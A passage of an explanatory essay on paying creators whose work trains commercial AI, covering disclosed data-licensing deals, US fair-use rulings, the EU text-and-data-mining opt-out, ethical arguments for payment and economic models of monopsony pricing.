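# Paying creators whose work trains commercial AI: collective licences, levies, dividends and public data trusts

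## How creative work reaches AI models and who is paid today

Companies train commercial AI models on very large collections of text, images, music and computer code. People made most of this material for some other purpose, such as selling a book or answering a stranger's question, and most of them receive nothing when a company sells access to its model. Artists' groups, economists and governments have proposed ways to change that. Some proposals would have the owners of works license them together. Others would set the price by law, put a levy on AI revenue into a fund, give a public body control of the data, or give contributors a stake in the models.

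The debate conflates three questions: whether AI companies owe anything, how much, and to whom. Someone can believe that a debt exists but doubt that anyone can price it, or accept a price but object to who receives the money. Discussing who receives it requires defining some terms, because the person who made a work often has no part in its sale.

A *creator* is the person who made the work. A *rightsholder* owns the copyright, and is often a publisher, record label or film studio that acquired it by contract. An *aggregator*, such as a stock-photo library or a forum, holds many people's works and sells access to them, usually without owning the copyright. A *developer* trains the model and sells access to it. These roles can overlap. A self-published novelist is both creator and rightsholder, and a newspaper group is a rightsholder that also sells works in bulk, as an aggregator does.

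### From a drawing and a forum answer to a paid product

Suppose an illustrator draws a heron and puts the picture on a personal website and in a stock library. An automated program called a crawler saves the picture from the website, along with the text around it. The illustrator signs no contract, gets no money and probably never learns of the visit. The stock library sells developers access to its catalogue, which includes the heron among a great many other files. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists four such sales by Shutterstock in 2024, to Amazon, Apple, Google and OpenAI, at $25–50 million each.

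Someone who explains on Reddit why a sourdough loaf collapses normally keeps the copyright in the answer, but on joining accepted terms that let the site reuse it very broadly. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) describes this as an implicit exchange of a free service for data rights. The site can license the accumulated posts years later, as Reddit does to Google for $60 million a year.

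The heron and the answer then go through much the same process. The developer filters the files and removes duplicates. For a language model, software cuts the text into short fragments called tokens, has the model predict each next token, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, whenever the prediction is off. An image generator typically learns to recover captioned pictures from visual noise. Training produces a very large set of weights, and no particular weight corresponds to the heron.

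The developer then charges for the model. When a subscriber asks for a picture of a wading bird, nothing in the output shows whose drawings contributed to it. Models do sometimes reproduce training images or passages of text, as Jia and colleagues note, but a royalty system could not rely on these accidental copies. Records of where a work came from are also often lost well before training. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% lacked licence information.

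### Three uses and three kinds of payment

*Pretraining*, that first broad round of training, uses the most existing work and has the weakest link to payment. Developers pay nothing for most scraped material. When they do buy material, they tend to pay a fixed fee for a copy or for a few years' access. Jia and colleagues found no sign in the disclosed news contracts of royalties that rise with use, retraining or later revenue. News Corp, the newspaper group, took part of its payment from OpenAI in credits for OpenAI's services rather than cash, an arrangement that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think makes a seller more dependent on the buyer.

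After pretraining, developers train models further on smaller sets of material, much of it made to order, such as worked solutions by specialists, graded answers and custom video. Creators of made-to-order work agree terms before making it and usually earn an hourly rate, to which an intermediary adds its own charge. Mercor, one such intermediary, had annual recurring revenue of $450 million by the time Oderinwale and Kazlauskas wrote. Our illustrator could earn money this way for new drawings, but would earn nothing more for the heron.

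In *retrieval*, also called retrieval-augmented generation or grounding, a chatbot responds to a user's question by fetching current web pages and composing an answer from them. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* points out that the model does not generally learn from the fetched text. The chatbot therefore has to fetch again for the next question, and the operator can log which page it used. This makes payment by use far more practical than for pretraining. The search company Perplexity shares revenue with news publishers, and in 2025 Google signed a deal with the Associated Press for up-to-date news in its Gemini chatbot. The sourdough answer could earn money here too, but the site would collect it.

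### What 73 public deals show

Jia and colleagues collected all the data deals they could find in news reports, press releases and company filings. They found 73 and recorded the buyer, seller, year, type of material and, where stated, price. Twenty-six of the deals were for news, 16 for images, 15 for academic publishing and 14 for user-generated content. OpenAI was the buyer in 24.

For 57 of the deals there is no public price. Six mention sharing revenue with the people or firms that supplied the material, and only one of those six comes with a figure: HarperCollins authors receive $2,500 a book, which is half of a $5,000 fee per title. The remaining 15 priced deals mention no revenue sharing and add up to $677.3 million. That total has been put together from rather different things:

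| Seller | Buyer | Stated price | Counted as ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | $250m over five years | 250 |
| Shutterstock (four deals) | Amazon, Apple, Google, OpenAI | $25–50m each | 100 |
| Taylor & Francis / Informa (two deals) | Microsoft; undisclosed | $10m; $65m | 75 |
| Tempus (health data) | Undisclosed | $72.8m | 72.8 |
| Reddit | Google | $60m a year | 60 |
| Wiley | Undisclosed | $44m | 44 |
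| Yelp | Perplexity | $25m | 25 |
| Reuters | Undisclosed | $22m | 22 |
| Axel Springer | OpenAI | Over $20m | 20 |
| Freepik | Undisclosed | $6m | 6 |
| X | Various | $2.5m a year | 2.5 |

The $677.3 million total is best read as a rough floor on what buyers had publicly committed, not as a yearly market size or a total of cash received. More than a third of it comes from one five-year contract, while annual fees are counted for only one year and ranges at their lowest figure. About a tenth of the money is for health data, which is not creative work in any ordinary sense. Reddit, for example, had data licences worth $203 million by early 2024, but the table includes only its Google deal, at one year's fee. Jia and colleagues report that none of the $203 million went to the volunteers who wrote the posts.

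The finding about creators needs similar care. One of the six cases is Perplexity's revenue sharing, which is with publishers and may or may not reach journalists. The list may also miss cases. It shows no revenue share for *Le Monde*'s deal with OpenAI, but Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that the newspaper's journalists get 25% of its licensing revenue, a term their unions won. In their own set of 24 major deals, 7 pay the original creators. The samples are too patchy to tell whether that rate or the list's six in 73 is closer to the truth, but in both, most deals are not recorded as paying creators.

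The list of public deals is also incomplete. Many contracts are confidential, and the disclosed ones are skewed towards large, American, English-language sellers, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. Four of the 73 entries are lawsuits rather than deals. The list does not separate payment for training from payment for retrieval, stops in 2025, and cannot include works that developers took without a contract, such as the illustrator's website. It also omits the market for commissioned data. Mercor's $450 million a year is about two-thirds of the survey's multi-year total, though the company keeps an unknown share of it.

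### American law: fair use, case by case

Copyright law determines whether a developer has to pay for creative work at all. In the United States, the answer depends on *fair use*, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on its market. The defendant's case is stronger if the use is *transformative*, meaning that it has a new purpose or character.

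Trial judges reached different results in 2025. In February a federal judge in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search engine on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. In June two judges in California sided with developers of language models on training. One of these cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, concerned books, many of them pirated. The judge considered the training separately from Anthropic's storage of pirated copies in a central library (EconoTimes, *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*) and held that only the training was fair use. Anthropic later agreed to pay to settle the piracy claims.

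Two days after *Bartz*, the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* also ruled for the developer, but on narrower ground. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he found Meta's use highly transformative, so the thirteen authors needed to win decisively on market harm, but they had put no evidence of it on the record. Authors with stronger evidence could do better. The thirteen have since asked the judge for permission to appeal, as Law360 reported in *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

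Ross's appeal was the first to be decided. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the ruling for Thomson Reuters and rejected the fair-use defence, as Claims Journal reported in *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Creators' lawyers will cite the decision, but its facts differ greatly from the heron example. Ross built a direct competitor to the database it copied, and its product pointed users to court opinions and generated no new text. The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), objects to the court's treatment of merger, the doctrine that copyright does not cover wording when an idea can be expressed in only a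 few ways.

American courts had not settled the general question by 5 November 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). In the New York litigation against OpenAI, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightsholders, argues that a robust market for training licences now exists and that harm to it should count against fair use. If judges accept this argument, the deals in the table become evidence of that market, and each developer that pays for data makes it slightly harder for later developers to defend using data without paying.

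### European law: an exception with an opt-out

Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for *text and data mining*, meaning automated analysis that extracts information such as patterns and trends, unless the rightsholder has reserved the right. For material online, the reservation has to be machine-readable. Developers do not have to pay for works they copy under this rule.

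The opt-out is awkward to use in practice. A common tool is robots.txt, a small file that lists the parts of a site crawlers should leave alone. The illustrator can put one on the personal website, but it has no effect on copies of the heron elsewhere, and if a publisher owns the copyright, the publisher decides whether to opt out. In *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission, Creative Commons complains that there is no agreed standard and that crawlers ignore existing tools. It wants an EU registry of opt-outs. Biga (2026) defends the opt-out system in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief with funding from Meta, but concedes that it requires standardised reservations to work. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft now intend to honour a common robots.txt signal against training, though the signal does not cover retrieval, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EuGH-Gutachten*.

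The EU's Court of Justice now has its first generative AI case, *Like Company v Google*. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, says Google used its articles to train Gemini and to answer users' questions. It relies on the press publishers' right, a separate EU right over the online use of press publications, rather than on copyright in the articles. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026.

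Szpunar thinks the Court should decline to answer on training. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles, and he does not consider training an "online use" of a press publication. He adds that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works if the developer has lawful access and respects opt-outs. This favours developers, but it is advice on a point he considers hypothetical, and in the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) he warns that some of his views on such points are provisional.

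His advice on retrieval addresses the actual dispute. He considers fetching articles for a chatbot's answer to be an online use that can infringe in two ways. The chatbot may get around a paywall or a block on scraping, or its answer may follow the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. He also rejects Google's argument that a publisher who leaves articles open has silently agreed to their reuse. Like Company may still lose. Its example was a Gemini summary of a story about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the summary included a pool, with dimensions, that the article never mentioned.

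None of this is law yet. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the opinion does not bind the judges, who were only beginning their deliberations. They had not ruled by mid-November. Even if they follow Szpunar, press publishers would gain the new leverage. The illustrator and the sourdough expert would have only the opt-out, to the extent that they control it.

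The amount of leverage publishers would gain is also disputed. Szpunar writes that his reading leaves them in "a strong bargaining position", since chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, points to an earlier passage of the same opinion, where Szpunar accepts that Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot. A publisher that blocks the bots may disappear from search results and lose most of its readers, while Google can get the story from another publisher.

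## Why creators might be owed payment

Whether developers ought to pay creators is a wider question than whether they have infringed copyright. Judges decide what current copyright law requires, but legislators can change it. Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, remarks that intellectual property law can deal with only a small fraction of AI's social, economic and ethical consequences.

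People who think developers should pay tend to give one of four reasons: the works belonged to somebody, supplying data is work, everyone helped to make the value in the models, or unpaid creators will produce less. These reasons often appear together in the same speech or petition, but they favour different recipients. Four cases help to tell them apart:

- a living novelist whose publisher owns the copyright in the novels
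- a volunteer Wikipedia editor, who chose to write under a licence that lets anyone reuse the text, even commercially, if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms
- an author who died so long ago that the copyright has expired
- the forum user who explained why the sourdough loaf collapsed

### Property: developers used the works without permission

1. Whoever creates a work, or buys the rights in it, owns it.
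2. A business that uses someone else's property needs the owner's permission.
3. Developers trained models on works without permission.
4. Developers therefore owe the owners payment.

Developers do copy the works. Szpunar concludes that training involves reproducing them, although he thinks the EU's mining exception allows this without unreasonably harming rightsholders. Whether developers had permission depends on the case. The Wikipedia editor gave it to everyone in advance. The forum user gave the site very broad rights, so a developer that buys the posts from the site has permission too. Nobody needs permission to use the dead author's books.

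The Wikipedia editor could still complain about the missing credit. The computer scientist Vincent treats consent, compensation and credit as separate issues, and thinks licences requiring attribution arguably already oblige developers to name their sources. But paying the editor would not satisfy a claim to credit.

Copyright owners do not control every business use of their work, because copyright is much narrower than ownership of an object such as a bicycle. It expires, it has exceptions, and it covers the wording of a text but not the facts or the style. The EU's press publishers' right has similar limits. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of Szpunar's advice, that right is meant to protect the investment in a publication without giving publishers a monopoly on the news. Much of what a model retains from a novel, such as grammar, facts and ways of building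 a scene, belongs to nobody.

Despite this objection, the property argument still has force, because the developer copied the whole book to get at the unowned parts, and the wording was much of what made the book useful. A list of the facts in a novel would teach a model little about prose. But the objection does weaken any claim to a share of everything the model later earns.

Another objection is that novelists learn their trade by reading other novelists and pay them no royalty for it. The judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* used this comparison, writing that the company's models had trained on books "like any reader aspiring to be a writer". The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* rejected it. According to *Making Sense of the First Two Gen AI Fair Use Rulings*, a commentary on the two decisions by the law firm Manatt, the comparison treats software as if it were human and overlooks its speed and scale.

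Even if the comparison holds, developers would still owe something. The aspiring writer or a library usually bought the book, and the writer pays nothing more to learn from it. By the same rule, a developer would have to buy one copy of each novel, at perhaps $15, however many customers later used the model. The *Bartz* judge took a similar position when he excused the training but not the library of pirated copies. The forum user would get nothing, since anyone could read the answer for free.

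The judge in *Kadrey* worried about scale. White & Case's *Two California District Judges Rule* quotes him as writing that no other use of copyrighted work "has anything near the potential to flood the market with competing works". A human reader becomes at most one rival author, while one model can write for millions of people. But this is a point about lost sales, and it would apply even if no one had copied anything. A company that hired ten thousand people to read novels and write competing ones might do similar harm without infringing any copyright. Critics who reject the comparison between AI training and human learning because of scale are therefore relying on the incentive argument.

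Property rights let owners refuse the use of their work as well as charge for it. Payment would do little to satisfy an illustrator who doesn't want their work used for training at all. The property argument therefore fits licences that owners can decline better than compulsory ones.

If the argument succeeds, the money goes to the owner, in the novelist's case the publisher, and the novelist receives whatever share the contract provides. Lawmakers can add a separate right to payment, as Belgium has done for authors and performers whose work appears on streaming and sharing platforms. These creators keep the right even after assigning their exclusive rights, and they cannot waive it. Advocate General Szpunar advised on 19 November 2026 that EU law does not in principle rule out separating payment from permission, though he objected to some of the Belgian details (Court of Justice of the European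 Union, *Opinion of the Advocate General at the Court*, 2026). Such a right is hard to defend on property grounds, because the novelist has already sold the property. Its defenders have to appeal to the labour the novelist put in, or to the novelist's weak position when signing the contract.

### Labour: supplying data is work

The best-known version of the labour argument predates chatbots. Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018), in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, objected that technology companies treat data as capital which the companies themselves create by observing people. They wanted the law and the market to recognise the people's part in producing it. Their case can be set out like this:

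1. People who supply data do productive work.
2. People who do productive work for a company deserve pay.
3. Companies pay little or nothing for data because a few large buyers face a great many sellers who cannot bargain.
4. Companies should therefore pay, and the people who supply data should be able to bargain together.

In *Should we treat data as labor?*, a short commentary on the same proposal, Lanier and Weyl give everyday examples of data work, such as tagging a friend in a photo or reviewing a barbershop. Users get free services in return, but Lanier and Weyl doubt this barter is the best arrangement available. A dominant buyer keeps the price low and buys less than a competitive market would, and unpaid people have little reason to supply better data. They suggest "data labor unions", which could call strikes and certify quality, and perhaps a minimum data wage. Posner and Weyl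 took the idea to a wider audience in their 2018 book *Radical Markets*, which compared data work to "women's work" that society had long taken for granted.

Jonker (2025), in *Is Data Labor?*, argues that supplying data usually isn't work in the everyday sense. In Jonker's example, Joti, an investment analyst, plays a video game to unwind after the day, while Johan, a professional player, plays the same game to practise a tactic. When their families call them to dinner, only Johan can say that he is busy. Jonker concludes that people call an activity work when they think it important and effortful enough to take priority over other things, and to deserve acknowledgement and pay. A professor who types a search query is working for the university, but few people would say that the professor is also working for the search engine.

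Jonker is writing about the data that platforms collect from their users. Creative work does much better on his test, because writing a novel takes effort and many people value the result. The same is true of a good Wikipedia article and, to some extent, of a careful answer about bread. The business ethicist Tae Wan Kim and Vincent go much further. According to Carnegie Mellon University, they argue in a paper that even browsing a social media feed or solving a reCAPTCHA, the puzzle that separates people from bots, supplies training data and should count as labour. Kim says the alternative is to see ourselves as "horses leaving digital manure behind".

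The second premise is the weaker one for creators, because they did not do the work *for* the developer. The novelist wrote for readers, under contract to a publisher. If my neighbour's garden raises the value of my house, I gain from the neighbour's work, but most people would say I owe nothing for it. The case for payment needs a further reason, such as that the developer copied the work or competes with the person who made it.

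Jonker's second approach avoids some of this difficulty. He argues that the law protects workers because they bargain from a weak position. Almost everyone has to sell their labour, an employer can usually manage without any one worker, and employment contracts leave employers a lot of discretion. Internet users are in a similar position. Nearly all of them hand over data, no platform depends on any one of them, and the terms of service allow open-ended reuse. So although he criticises the slogan, Jonker favours exploring data unions and data strikes, whether or not supplying data is "really" work.

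His reasoning also counts against giving users individual ownership of their data. People with no bargaining power would probably sell or give away those rights and end up roughly where they are now. The forum user did something similar by accepting the site's terms, which nobody negotiates.

The most common objection to paying people like the forum user is that one person's contribution is tiny. Jonker agrees that the marginal value of one user's data, meaning what it adds when everyone else's data is already there, is very close to zero. Suppose a million people post on a forum, and their posts together add €50 million to the value of a model. The developer would not notice if one person's posts disappeared, but would lose €50 million if they all did. Paying people their marginal value would give each of them almost nothing, while dividing the total equally would give each of them €50.

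The objection rules out pricing people one at a time, but the million contributors together may still deserve payment. The objection also matters in practice, because a €50 payment is worthwhile only if finding the person and sending the money costs much less than that.

The labour argument gives the novelist a claim, and gives forum users one as a group. It gives none to the publisher, who only owns the work, or to the dead author's heirs, who did none of the writing. The Wikipedia editor did plenty of work but volunteered for it, and chose a free licence rather than having one imposed by a platform's lawyers, so both of Jonker's approaches support the editor's claim less than the forum user's.

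### Commons: everyone made the value

1. Much of the value of AI models comes from a body of knowledge that very many people built and maintain together.
2. Nobody can separate out each person's part.
3. Whoever makes large private profits from a shared resource owes something back to the people who share it.
4. Developers should therefore pay the public, or the institutions that maintain the resource.

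Huang and Siddarth (2023), in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, describe how much models draw on shared resources, including Wikipedia, thousands of years' worth of books and billions of Reddit comments. They also count work that produces no text. Common Crawl, a non-profit, keeps open copies of much of the web. OpenAI selected web pages for an early training set partly by Reddit users' votes on links, so people who voted but wrote nothing also helped to choose the training data.

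This shared knowledge created only part of the value. Developers also need and pay for chips, electricity, engineers and work commissioned from specialists. The commons argument can support a claim to part of the profits, but it does not establish how large that part should be.

The premise that developers owe something back is harder to defend. A Wikipedia article is nonrival, so training a model on it leaves no less of it for anyone else. Publishers sell Jane Austen's novels and novelists borrow old plots without paying the public, and it is not clear why developers should be treated differently. Huang and Siddarth ask whether companies have a duty to compensate the commons or its contributors, but do not settle the question. They also note that ordinary users, some of them contributors, benefit from the models too.

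One possible answer is that AI companies damage the resource by filling the web with unreliable text, or by answering questions so conveniently that people stop visiting and improving the sites that the answers came from. In that case, the money should go to the people and organisations that repair and maintain the resource. The other is that the profits are unusually large and rest on an inheritance that nobody alive earned, so everyone should have a share, through either a payment to every citizen or public ownership of part of the industry.

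Creative Commons, the organisation behind widely used free licences, prefers that payment go towards the upkeep of shared information. In its submission to the European Commission, it proposes a levy to finance a general fund for open information, and specifies that the levy should create no right to individual remuneration. A Wikipedia editor might see better servers and tools but would not be paid. Dead authors' books would count as part of the shared inheritance, although the money would go to the living. A novelist would get no more than any other citizen.

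Vincent points to a conflict between this argument and the previous two. Data markets must exclude people who do not pay, while open-knowledge projects try to exclude nobody. Knowledge that one group gives away can also reduce what another group can charge, so the Wikipedia editor's free contributions may slightly lower the price of the novelist's work.

### Incentives: unpaid creators will produce less

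1. Society benefits from new human work.
2. Creators will make less of it if they cannot earn enough from it.
3. AI models reduce what creators earn.
4. Payments from developers would bring back enough new work to justify their cost.
5. The law should therefore require such payments.

This argument concerns future work and does not depend on anyone having been wronged. The *Kadrey* judge wrote that copyright law's most important aim is "preserving the incentive for human beings to create", as quoted by Manatt. But the writers who sued in that case lost for lack of evidence of market harm, and the claim that models reduce earnings needs proof for each kind of work.

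Payment also does more to encourage new work from some creators than from others. A novelist may need an income to write the next book, but paying for a dead author's work cannot lead that author to write more. Wikipedia editors and forum users were already writing for free, and although contributions to some sites have fallen, a fee might not bring contributors back. Vincent suggests that some volunteers may become discouraged when private companies profit from work they gave away. If so, paying to keep the project open may do more good than paying the individuals.

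The incentive argument gives less support to paying for old works than campaigners often assume, because a payment today cannot affect whether someone wrote a book in 2010. It can only encourage new books, by helping the author keep writing or by giving other authors reason to expect that developers will pay them later. The money therefore needs to reach someone whose decisions it will affect, which usually means the author but can mean the publisher if it uses the money to finance more books.

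The premise about costs has attracted the most money. Meta paid for *The Battle for Data*, a brief by Biga that the Lisbon Council, a think tank, published in September 2026. It compares the EU's opt-out with an unrestricted exception for data mining and an opt-in system, in which developers need permission first. Biga estimates that an unrestricted exception could add €1.2 trillion to EU GDP by 2035. In his central scenario, the opt-out keeps €942 billion of that gain, and he calls the €258 billion lost the price of letting creators reserve their rights.

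Biga's main explanation is the difficulty of reaching agreement. If developers need permission for every item, any one of many people can block a project and a valuable resource goes underused, a problem economists call the tragedy of the anticommons. He adds that AI companies can move to countries with looser rules, that fees imposed too early could shrink the industry that creators hope to earn from, and that copyright still protects creators against infringing outputs.

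The anticommons point has some merit, since nobody could negotiate separately with every forum user. But it is a much stronger argument against requiring individual permission than against payment, because under a compulsory levy no creator can block the use of their work.

There are reasons to doubt the headline figures besides who paid for them. Biga says that the opt-out preserves €942 billion compared with opt-in, and also that €942 billion is what the opt-out keeps of the full €1.2 trillion. Together, these claims imply that the gain under opt-in would be about zero, which is a very strong assumption. Implement Consulting Group's *The TDM Equation* (2026), a similar study commissioned by Google and the technology trade association CCIA Europe, also arrives at €1.2 trillion, but as a yearly gain under the EU's *current* rules. Such forecasts have been challenged before. SOMO's *Innovation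 or irrelevance* describes a Google-funded report that predicted a loss of two million jobs and €85 billion from earlier EU technology rules. A former chief competition economist at the Commission quickly debunked it.

A GDP total also cannot show whether payment is worthwhile, because a payment is mostly a transfer. Suppose a levy moves €1 billion from AI developers to writers. Society still has that money, so the cost to society is that of running the scheme, say €50 million, plus the value of the useful AI services that higher prices discourage, say €150 million. The levy is worthwhile if it leads to new writing worth more than €200 million to society. These numbers are invented, but testing the incentive argument requires estimates of this kind, and Biga's headline figures do not include them.

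### Who each argument would pay

The table assumes that each argument succeeds, and shows who would then receive the money.

| Case | Property | Labour | Commons | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living novelist, publisher owns the rights | The publisher | The novelist | The public or a shared fund | The novelist; the publisher if it finances new books |
| Wikipedia editor | Nobody, though the editor may deserve credit | The editor, but the claim is weak | Wikipedia and similar projects, or the public | The project, if money helps to keep editors writing |
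| Long-dead author | Nobody | Nobody | The public or a shared fund | Nobody |
| Forum user | The site if it licensed the posts; the user if the developer scraped them | Forum users as a group | The public or a shared fund | Users or the site, if answers would otherwise dry up |

No row of the table has the same recipient in every column, because who should be paid depends largely on the reason for paying. For example, a human rights argument, which holds that authors have an interest in their work that no contract can remove, would favour the novelist over the publisher. But the commons argument leaves open whether to pay citizens or institutions, and lawmakers can change who holds a property right.

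A scheme can rest on several of these reasons, for instance by paying owners for licences and also financing a public fund. A problem arises when the reason given does not support paying the chosen recipient. If a campaign describes struggling novelists and then asks for payments to copyright owners, it argues from labour or incentives but proposes a remedy based on property, and the money would go to the novelists' publishers.

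## Why an ordinary market underpays creators

If courts decided that developers need permission for every protected work they train on, rightsholders could charge for access. Economists still have several reasons to doubt that an ordinary market would pay creators well. Some of those reasons would hold even if it cost nothing to find a work's owner and agree a contract.

### One work, any number of users

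A novel or a drawing is nonrival, meaning that any number of developers can train on it at once. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, study the effects of this property for data in general. They compare data to what a car industry's machines would be if every worker could use all of them at the same time.

Wide use of data could therefore bring large gains, but companies that own data may hoard it for fear that a rival will use it to overtake them. Jones and Tonetti give the example of software that diagnoses skin cancer from labelled photographs. It would work better if developers could use photographs from every hospital, but a single hospital may gain too little from selling its own. If patients owned the data, they could sell it to every interested company. In Jones and Tonetti's numerical examples, consumer ownership comes close to the best possible outcome,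 even after accounting for people's wish for privacy.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants creators to own rights, but it does not apply neatly to novels. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, in *Is data nonrivalrous*, points out that the conclusions depend on how Jones and Tonetti define data and rivalry. Data in their analysis is a by-product of consumption, so every mile someone drives produces a little more of it, whereas a novel may take years of work.

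*Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Lutes, 2025), a volume by economists whom the US Copyright Office convened, describes the resulting problem. A book is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to copy. Once it exists, any price above the cost of copying shuts out some people who could have used it without depriving anyone else. But if the price is zero, the author may never recover the cost of writing it. Copyright is a compromise that lets owners charge and accepts that some users will go without.

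Nonrivalry also weakens the bargaining position of anyone selling an existing work. Unless the AI model takes away customers, the illustrator who drew the heron gives up very little by licensing the drawing to one more developer, so a small payment is better than none. A developer that knows this can make a very low offer.

### When one person's data reveals another's

Prices fall further when sellers have similar things to sell. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) studies this effect for personal data. Suppose Ana would want €100 to tell a company her genetic risk of a disease. If her brother sells the company his own test results without asking her, it can make a good guess about her risk. Ana then has less privacy to protect and might accept €30.

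Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that data markets lead to low prices and too much sharing. Under some conditions, closing the market would make people better off. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse. Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a mediator handle the sharing instead.

Creators' works also overlap, as when two hundred people explain on a forum why a sourdough loaf collapses. But these people posted their answers for others to read, so they have no secret to protect, and a low price for their posts does not show that they are sharing too much. A low price does harm if it discourages people from making good new work. To study that, economists need a model in which people choose how much effort to put in.

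### The argument for leaving it to bargaining

The main argument for relying on the market comes from a 1960 article by the economist Ronald Coase. If the law makes clear who owns what, and bargaining costs nothing, people should strike every deal that benefits both sides. Say the heron is worth €5 to a developer and the illustrator would accept €2. They will agree on a price in between. If the heron is worth only €1 to the developer, they will make no deal, and nothing is lost. If the law let the developer use the heron for free, the developer would still use it when it was worth €5, and the only difference would be that the illustrator wasn't paid. So if the argument is right, works will be used efficiently, but creators may or may not be paid much.

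The usual reply is that bargaining costs too much. Tracing the illustrator, checking who owns the copyright and agreeing a price might cost €20, when the two sides stand to gain only €3. Lutes expects efficient bargaining only for what he calls "bounded" AI models, whose training sources are easy to identify, such as a script-writing tool trained on one television show. General-purpose models do not fit that description. Large owners can still negotiate, and *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes how the Associated Press licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in 2023 while other media organisations went to court.

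Jones and Tonetti add a difficulty that comes from nonrivalry. One company's use of data does not use it up, so someone who has sold data to that company can sell it again to a competitor. Buyers who do not trust a promise to sell only once will not pay for exclusivity. Jones and Tonetti assume this distrust rather than derive it, though they note that companies have often broken their word about how they use data.

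If the cost of bargaining were the only obstacle, cheaper licensing would remove it.

### One buyer and a costless contract

*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its economic model, creators have full rights over their work and negotiation is free, but there is only one developer to sell to, which makes the market a *monopsony*. The developer sets a price per unit of effort, each creator decides how much effort to put in, and the developer trains an AI model on the resulting work. "Effort" here means the quality of the finished work, which both sides can verify.

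In the simplest case, creators' works do not overlap at all. Each unit of effort then adds one unit to the developer's revenue, so revenue equals total effort. Effort *h* costs the creator *ch*²/2, where *c* sets how steeply costs rise as the work gets better.

1. At a price of *p* per unit, a creator gains *ph* − *ch*²/2, which is highest at *h* = *p*/*c*. To obtain effort *h*, the developer therefore has to offer *p* = *ch*.
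2. The developer earns *h* − *ph*, or *h* − *ch*². This is highest at *h* = 1/(2*c*).
3. A social planner, meaning someone who wants the largest total gain for both sides, ignores the payment because it only moves money between them. The planner maximises *h* − *ch*²/2, which is highest at *h* = 1/*c*.

The market therefore delivers half the best level of effort. The table shows the amounts for one creator when *c* is 0.1 and each unit of effort is worth €1 to the developer.

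| | Price the developer chooses | Price that brings the best effort |
|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | €0.50 | €1.00 |
| Effort | 5 units | 10 units |
| Developer's revenue | €5.00 | €10.00 |
| Payment to creator | €2.50 | €10.00 |
| Creator's cost | €1.25 | €5.00 |
| Creator's gain | €1.25 | €5.00 |
| Developer's profit | €2.50 | €0.00 |
| Total gain | €3.75 | €5.00 |

At five units, a little more effort would bring the developer €1 per unit and cost the creator only 50 cents per unit, so it would produce a net gain. But to get it, the developer would also have to raise the price of the five units it already buys, which would cost it another 50 cents per extra unit. Buying more would therefore bring no extra profit, so the developer stops at five units.

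Dai and colleagues also consider what happens if developers can take works for free. Creators in their model then make no effort at all, because they have no readers, employer or love of writing to motivate them. Real creators often have other reasons to work. The forum user, for example, explained the sourdough problem for nothing. The model is therefore more useful for thinking about the extra work that payments from developers could encourage. It also leaves out harm to creators' other sales, which payment could worsen, according to *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026).

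The shortfall in effort also depends on the kind of contract. Because both sides can verify quality, the developer could commission a work of quality 10 for a flat €5.10 and pay nothing for anything worse. The creator would cover the €5 cost and keep 10 cents, while the developer would make €4.90, almost twice its profit in the table. Dai and colleagues discuss a related arrangement in which the developer pays the full €1 per unit but charges creators a fee in advance. They reject it partly because creators would distrust a buyer who asked them for money, an objection that doesn't apply to a flat commission.

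With such a commission, a powerful buyer gets the best amount of work out of creators and still keeps nearly all the gain. That would largely satisfy someone who wants payment only as an incentive, but not someone who thinks creators deserve a fair return for their labour.

### The originality penalty

Works usually overlap. Dai and colleagues treat each work as an imperfect guess at the best answer to a user's question. Part of the error is the creator's own, and effort reduces it. The rest is shared with other creators, such as a common prejudice or a fashionable plot, and extra effort does not remove it. A number β measures how closely a creator follows the crowd, with β = 0 for a fully original creator.

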